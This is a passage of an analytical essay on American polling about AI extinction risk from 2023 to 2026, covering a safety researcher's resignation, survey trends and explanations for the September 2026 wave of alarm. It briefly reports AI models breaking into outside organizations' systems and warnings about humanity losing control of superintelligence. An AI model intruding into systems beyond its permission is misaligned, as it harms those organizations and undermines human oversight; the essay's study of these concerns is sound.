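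Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks that life inside the labs distorts judgment. He accepts that Coxon acted sincerely and that a substantial group of lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, agree with Coxon. But he writes that his friends elsewhere commonly find people at the labs, especially Anthropic, out of touch and working with "a religious energy". He also suggests that many of these researchers are confident AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate because they bet on AI early, when hardly anyone else did, and were repeatedly proved right. Their success over the past ten years doesn't make this forecast correct, and Lambert expects people and organizations to slow the process down. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological disasters seriously.

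His evidence is the impression of one circle of friends, who compete with the labs or work outside them. He says he feels exposed as a supporter of freely available models, which governments might restrict if alarm keeps growing. Outsiders can also be out of touch, because people who have never used a company's unreleased models can't know whether its staff are overreacting to them.

The July letter counts against the idea that staff are under strong pressure to sound alarmed. Amodei signed it and the company endorsed it, yet about nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign. If refusing had been dangerous, nearly all of them would have signed. At least one Anthropic signer also felt free to add that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.

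Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to suffer from "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. He also wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. If he is right, the two companies' employees differ in what they fear, and fear of rivals may affect the pace of work more than fear of the technology does. His remark about OpenAI is hard to reconcile with his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone.

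Many critics suspected a motive other than social pressure, arguing that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and to invite rules that would burden smaller competitors. The unvested shares make this implausible for Coxon, and Goedecke thinks that people who stated the same beliefs for two decades, when there was no stock to promote, deserve to be treated as sincere. The argument is stronger against the companies than against their researchers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law requires them to disclose serious risks to investors. A prospectus that mentions extinction wouldn't show what executives privately believe, though, because lawyers list as many risks as they can.

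An anonymous survey inside the labs could separate most of these explanations. It would need to ask employees for their estimates when they are hired and again a year or two later, and record their seniority and which internal results they had seen. If new employees arrived calm and grew frightened whether or not they had seen those results, that would support Lambert's view. If fear rose mainly among those who had seen the results, it would be better evidence of danger, and the companies could let outsiders examine the results.

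## Waves of public alarm about AI from 2023 to 2026

Few people outside the field had followed researchers' long argument about whether AI could cause human extinction, so the warnings of September 2026 seemed new to most of the public. But pollsters had been asking Americans about this danger since 2023, and their polls show how worried people were before and after the alarm.

### One question, asked for three years

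Our World in Data notes that most surveys on AI capture a single moment, which makes it hard to see whether attitudes are changing. The polling company YouGov, however, has repeatedly asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In most of these polls it has also asked whether AI's effects on society will be good or bad.

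| YouGov poll | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | – |
| November 2023 | 43% | – |
| March 2024 | 39% | 42% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 37% | 40% |
| June 2025 | 43% | 47% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | 46% |

Most of these polls questioned about 1,100 people and have a margin of error of about four points. Two such polls must differ by five or six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall to late 2024 and the rise since then were both at least that large, but the difference between June 2025 and spring 2026 was smaller. By spring 2026, worry about extinction had returned to roughly its 2023 level, five months before Jacob Coxon became publicly known.

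The 2023 figure may not have been a peak, because YouGov has no earlier reading. At the time, ChatGPT was five months old, and more than 1,000 technology leaders had just called for a pause in developing the largest systems. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction came the following month. If prominent warnings were enough to spread fear, concern should have been higher after them. Yet YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a poll of 1,989 adults that November, put it at 43%. Concern may have jumped over the summer, but if so it had fallen back by then.

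Another yearly series covers AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, the year when ordinary people could first try a capable chatbot. It was 51%, 50% and 52% in the next three years. The latest survey, of 3,488 people, has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the changes since 2023 are too small to mean much.

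Those national totals stayed flat even though concern moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

### What the wording can show

YouGov's question doesn't show whether people who say they are "somewhat concerned" that AI will end the human race think this is fairly likely, or very unlikely but so terrible that a small chance bothers them.

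YouGov first asked people whether they were concerned that AI could end the human race in a poll of 20,810 adults. Before that question, the poll mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics commonly suspected that this had frightened people. Soon afterwards, YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adults. It moved the mention of those fears to the end, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end the human race, as 10% did. The share who were concerned was 46% in both polls.

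The number is less striking in comparison with other dangers, as AI ranked fifth of nine. About two-thirds of people were concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, and as many were concerned that a world war would. Pandemics and climate change each worried just over half. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so some people must express concern about almost any danger a pollster names.

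Inconsistent answers also inflate the figure for AI. Earlier in the same poll, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, slightly fewer than the 46% who were concerned about AI causing it, even though everyone in the second group belongs in the first. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event likelier than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause makes the event easier to picture, which the availability heuristic would predict makes it seem likelier. In another YouGov poll, from early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with the 45% who were concerned about AI that spring, though the gap could be due to chance.

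The question is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans expect a catastrophe, but a better measure of change, since the same wording should mislead people by about the same amount each time. Answers to differently worded questions may not move together, because extinction and AI in daily life worry different people. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those over 65. In Pew's survey that year, which asked about AI in daily life, the older group was more concerned, by 61% to 42%.

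### The calm of 2024

There is as much reason to suspect that the calm before the alarm of 2026 was a cascade as to suspect that the alarm was. In 2024, AI became more capable and researchers kept resigning and issuing warnings, yet the share of Americans who worried about extinction fell to 36%. Nothing had happened to show that the danger was smaller than people had thought in 2023.

Growing familiarity with AI may have helped calm people, but it is hard to argue that it was the only reason. In its late 2024 poll, YouGov reported that 59% of Americans used AI tools at least occasionally, up from 51% that March. But in 2023, people who used AI often were the most worried, with 63% concerned about extinction compared with 37% of those who never used it. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Young people both use AI more and worry more about extinction,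 so these figures don't show how using AI affects a person's concern.

Part of the drop in concern may be specific to one poll. The survey that began on November 27, 2024, found the lowest concern in the series about extinction, AI's effect on society, and workers losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI. Among workers, 28% feared such losses, compared with 34% or 35% in July 2023, March 2024, August 2024 and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The poll took place within a month of a presidential election, and an unusual sample or national mood would shift all the answers in the same direction. By March 2025, the negative view of AI's effect on society had risen by six points. Worry about extinction was still only 37%, so its decline was probably real.

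Other evidence is mixed. A yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup also found that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before becoming less favorable in 2026, especially among young adults (Gallup, 2026). Pew's measure of general concern fell by only a point between 2023 and 2024, within the margin of error. YouGov also asks people to choose words that describe how they feel about advances in AI, and their choices hardly changed. The share choosing "cautious" was 54% in YouGov (2024), 53% at the end of that year and 54% in spring 2026, and the share choosing "concerned" stayed between 46% and 49%.

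The simplest explanation for the calm is that there was little frightening news. Americans who had read about extinction in spring 2023 spent the next year and a half seeing chatbots do ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. A quiet year is some evidence that the risk that year was low, but almost none about systems that nobody had built yet. People may also have copied each other's calm, but the polls can't show whether they copied each other's calm or fear.

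It is much less likely that worried people were hiding their views. They answered alone, on a screen, and nearly half had admitted to the worry in 2023. Whatever was happening inside the AI companies, the public had little hidden fear that could surface later. Support for more regulation of AI also did not fall as people became calmer. It was 67% in March 2024 and 68% at the end of the year.

### Thinking it likely and thinking about it

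The political magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) that 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without ranking AI highly, only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly. That means roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares rough, but people who expected AI to wipe out humanity seem to have been scarcely more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue.

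Voters who don't name AI as one of their top two issues may still care about it, since they have to choose between AI and problems they deal with every week, such as prices, health care and immigration. Some may think extinction is likely, but only in a few centuries, and others may see nothing that they or their representative could do about it. Some may have said "likely" without meaning much by it, like the people who worried about aliens. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polls, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people feel the effects themselves, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls gave little hint of how badly Republicans would do in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court had overturned Roe v. Wade.

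This gap matters because an availability cascade can work on attention as well as belief. If a quarter of voters already believe a disaster is likely but seldom think about it, a burst of talk only has to remind them of the risk, without persuading them of anything.

### September 2026

Coxon's resignation did that more effectively than any earlier warning. Axios reported that his post had more than 110 million views within days. By Lichtenberg's figures for the earlier resignations, that is about 18 times as many as Jan Leike's and about 110 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's, though Leike's message was nearly the same.

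Lichtenberg's Fortune article carries a note that the magazine's journalists used generative AI as a research tool, so its figures should be checked. Axios's separate count supports its view count for Coxon. Elsewhere, the article treats those views as "over 100 million accounts" that are telling us something. But one person can produce several views, and the count includes people who scrolled past the post or hated it, so it doesn't measure the number of accounts or endorsements.

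Support from other researchers helped the post spread, as did a difference in how insiders and outsiders understood its language. According to Axios, the post became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague of Coxon's, publicly backed it. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and joined its board that same week, wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Axios also noted that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while outsiders heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving the next generation of planes a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

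Politicians from both American parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited his colleagues to a briefing on AI's dangers. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour member of Parliament wanted to ban the development of out-of-control models. Lichtenberg writes that none of the four earlier warnings he counts had produced such a quick response from both parties. The following week Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, said the country needed to "pump the brakes" until it had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

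News coverage of polls can also feed an informational cascade. Three reports appear to describe the same Politico survey. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Someone who sees a moderate risk is not necessarily terrified, but a reader who saw only the last headline would have read that most Americans were.

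### What moved and what did not

Later polls by other organizations also found widespread concern. On September 18, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that more wanted to slow AI development than to stop it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned.

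Comparing that 73% with YouGov's 45% from the spring can't show that fear rose, because the two polls asked different questions. It takes much less worry to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race, and there is no earlier answer to the question that produced the 73%. Among the questions that do have a usable earlier result, the trends are mixed.

| Question | Before the alarm | After it began |
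|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew Research Center, then AP-NORC) | 63%, February 2026 | 64%, October |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September |

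Quinnipiac described the answers to its question about whether AI will do more harm or good as little changed since March. The figures on whether AI is advancing too fast come from different pollsters. The February figure is from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and the October figure is from an AP-NORC Center poll reported in Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In a YouGov poll in May the share was 71%, so there is no sign that the events of September made more people think AI was moving too fast.

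Views on extinction did change, but only among liberals. The last two rows come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults, a 19-point rise among them adds about five points to the national figure even if nobody else's view changes. However, the comparison starts in 2023, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came in September. There was already a partisan gap early in 2026, when 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That gap may have been quite new, because an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found that people's politics made no significant difference to how much AI worried them overall.

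The parties also split on how serious the risks were. In a September 18 to 21 poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The parties had been much closer on whether AI was advancing too quickly. In a poll from around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said it was (YouGov, 2026).

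### Four explanations

Lichtenberg suggests that the September alarm was an availability cascade, perhaps set off by something as arbitrary as an algorithm's timing or which accounts shared the post first. Marc Andreessen's general theory of cascades leads to the same conclusion, and he had already called the fear of AI a moral panic in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His firm has invested heavily in AI companies, so he stands to lose money if alarm leads to strict rules. That is a reason to look for his evidence, and his theory alone provides no evidence about AI.

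The researcher Nathan Lambert thinks the fear caught on because the public was already inclined to believe it, and Lichtenberg and Axios both acknowledge that this may be so. Another explanation is that people were responding sensibly to AI models breaking into outside organizations' systems that summer. It is also possible that the anger was mostly about jobs, electricity bills and data centers, and that extinction gave it a more dramatic subject. These explanations are compatible, but they predict different things about when worry should have risen and among whom.

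The timing suggests that the public was already receptive to alarm about AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm than good from AI in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. Over the same months, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Worry about extinction rose from 37% in March 2025 to 45% a year later. These increases all came before the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation, so neither can have caused them.

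The shift in opinion on data centers is harder to date. Lichtenberg writes that it came in February and March 2026, when an even three-way split became majority opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) polled Americans in those same weeks and found 49% opposed to new data centers in their area, 21% in favor and 30% neutral. In a Quinnipiac poll that March, 65% opposed having one in their community, and 72% cited the cost of electricity, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). The two polls probably differ partly because so many people chose Annenberg's neutral answer, but opposition was already strong by spring. Lichtenberg reports that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from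 each party, later moved to pause or restrict building.

The public's existing receptiveness to alarm doesn't explain why the wave came in September. The July staff letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed its break-in, when the public was just as unhappy about jobs and data centers. Its signers included people far more senior than Coxon, but it drew a much smaller reaction. The letter made a policy request, whereas Coxon's resignation was a story about one man giving up his shares, which was easier to picture and repeat. That difference fits the theory of availability, although luck could also explain a single case.

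The belief that AI will reduce jobs seems to have spread more through talk than through personal experience. At the end of 2024, 13% of Americans had lost a job or hours because of AI or knew somebody who had. The figure was still about 13% in spring 2026, counting everyone who did not answer "no" or "not sure" (YouGov 2026). The share of workers worried about their own job or hours was 36%, much the same as in 2023. Yet the share of people expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country rose from 57% in March 2024 to 64%. People in Pachur's studies of causes of death judged risks by cases among their own acquaintances, but here belief rose without an increase in such cases. The forecast could still be sound, because a worker who sees AI do more of her tasks each month has reason to expect layoffs before anyone she knows is fired.

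Of the four, only the break-ins bear on how dangerous AI is. If they had been the main cause of the alarm, people should have come out of the summer afraid of AI agents acting by themselves. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents. The break-ins may still have been a cause, since a third of the country is a large share, and a system that can hack a company is also worrying in the hands of a criminal. But most people's fear matches neither what happened in July nor Coxon's warning about losing control, so they seem to have heard that AI could kill us and supplied their own idea of how.

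It is also difficult to see why the break-ins would have alarmed liberals but left conservatives' views unchanged. A cascade can produce this split because it spreads among people who trust the same sources. The consultancy Engagious (2026) found a similar split when it tested a political message telling people to worry about an AI catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found the message fairly convincing, and conservatives did not. The cultural theory of risk would also predict a split once the danger had taken on a political meaning, so the pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. It is evidence only against the idea that the whole country was reacting to the same evidence in the same way.

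Engagious also found that people supported the six policies it tested, including a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. National polling in spring 2026, when the subject was not front-page news, found that 75% of Americans already wanted more regulation of AI. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development. The public had therefore wanted rules for years before politicians spoke up in September, and the alarm made politicians pay more attention to that demand.

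YouGov asked the extinction question in spring and again in September, but separating the effect of the break-ins from that of the resignation would have required a poll in August. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings, so the effect was not confined to places with a dispute over data centers like America's. But the British had also read about the break-ins, and their newspapers covered Coxon too, so this poll cannot separate the two effects either.

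By early December it was too soon to say whether the worry would outlast the coverage. AP-NORC's October figure hardly differs from Pew's in February, but it measures views on speed, which had not moved in September either. After 2023, concern about extinction took about 20 months to fall by ten points. If the liberals who became worried by September 2026 calm down at the same rate, polls of a thousand people won't reliably show it until late 2027. A fall would not prove that they had been wrong, and it would be worth asking, as it is about 2024, what, if anything, had made AI safer.
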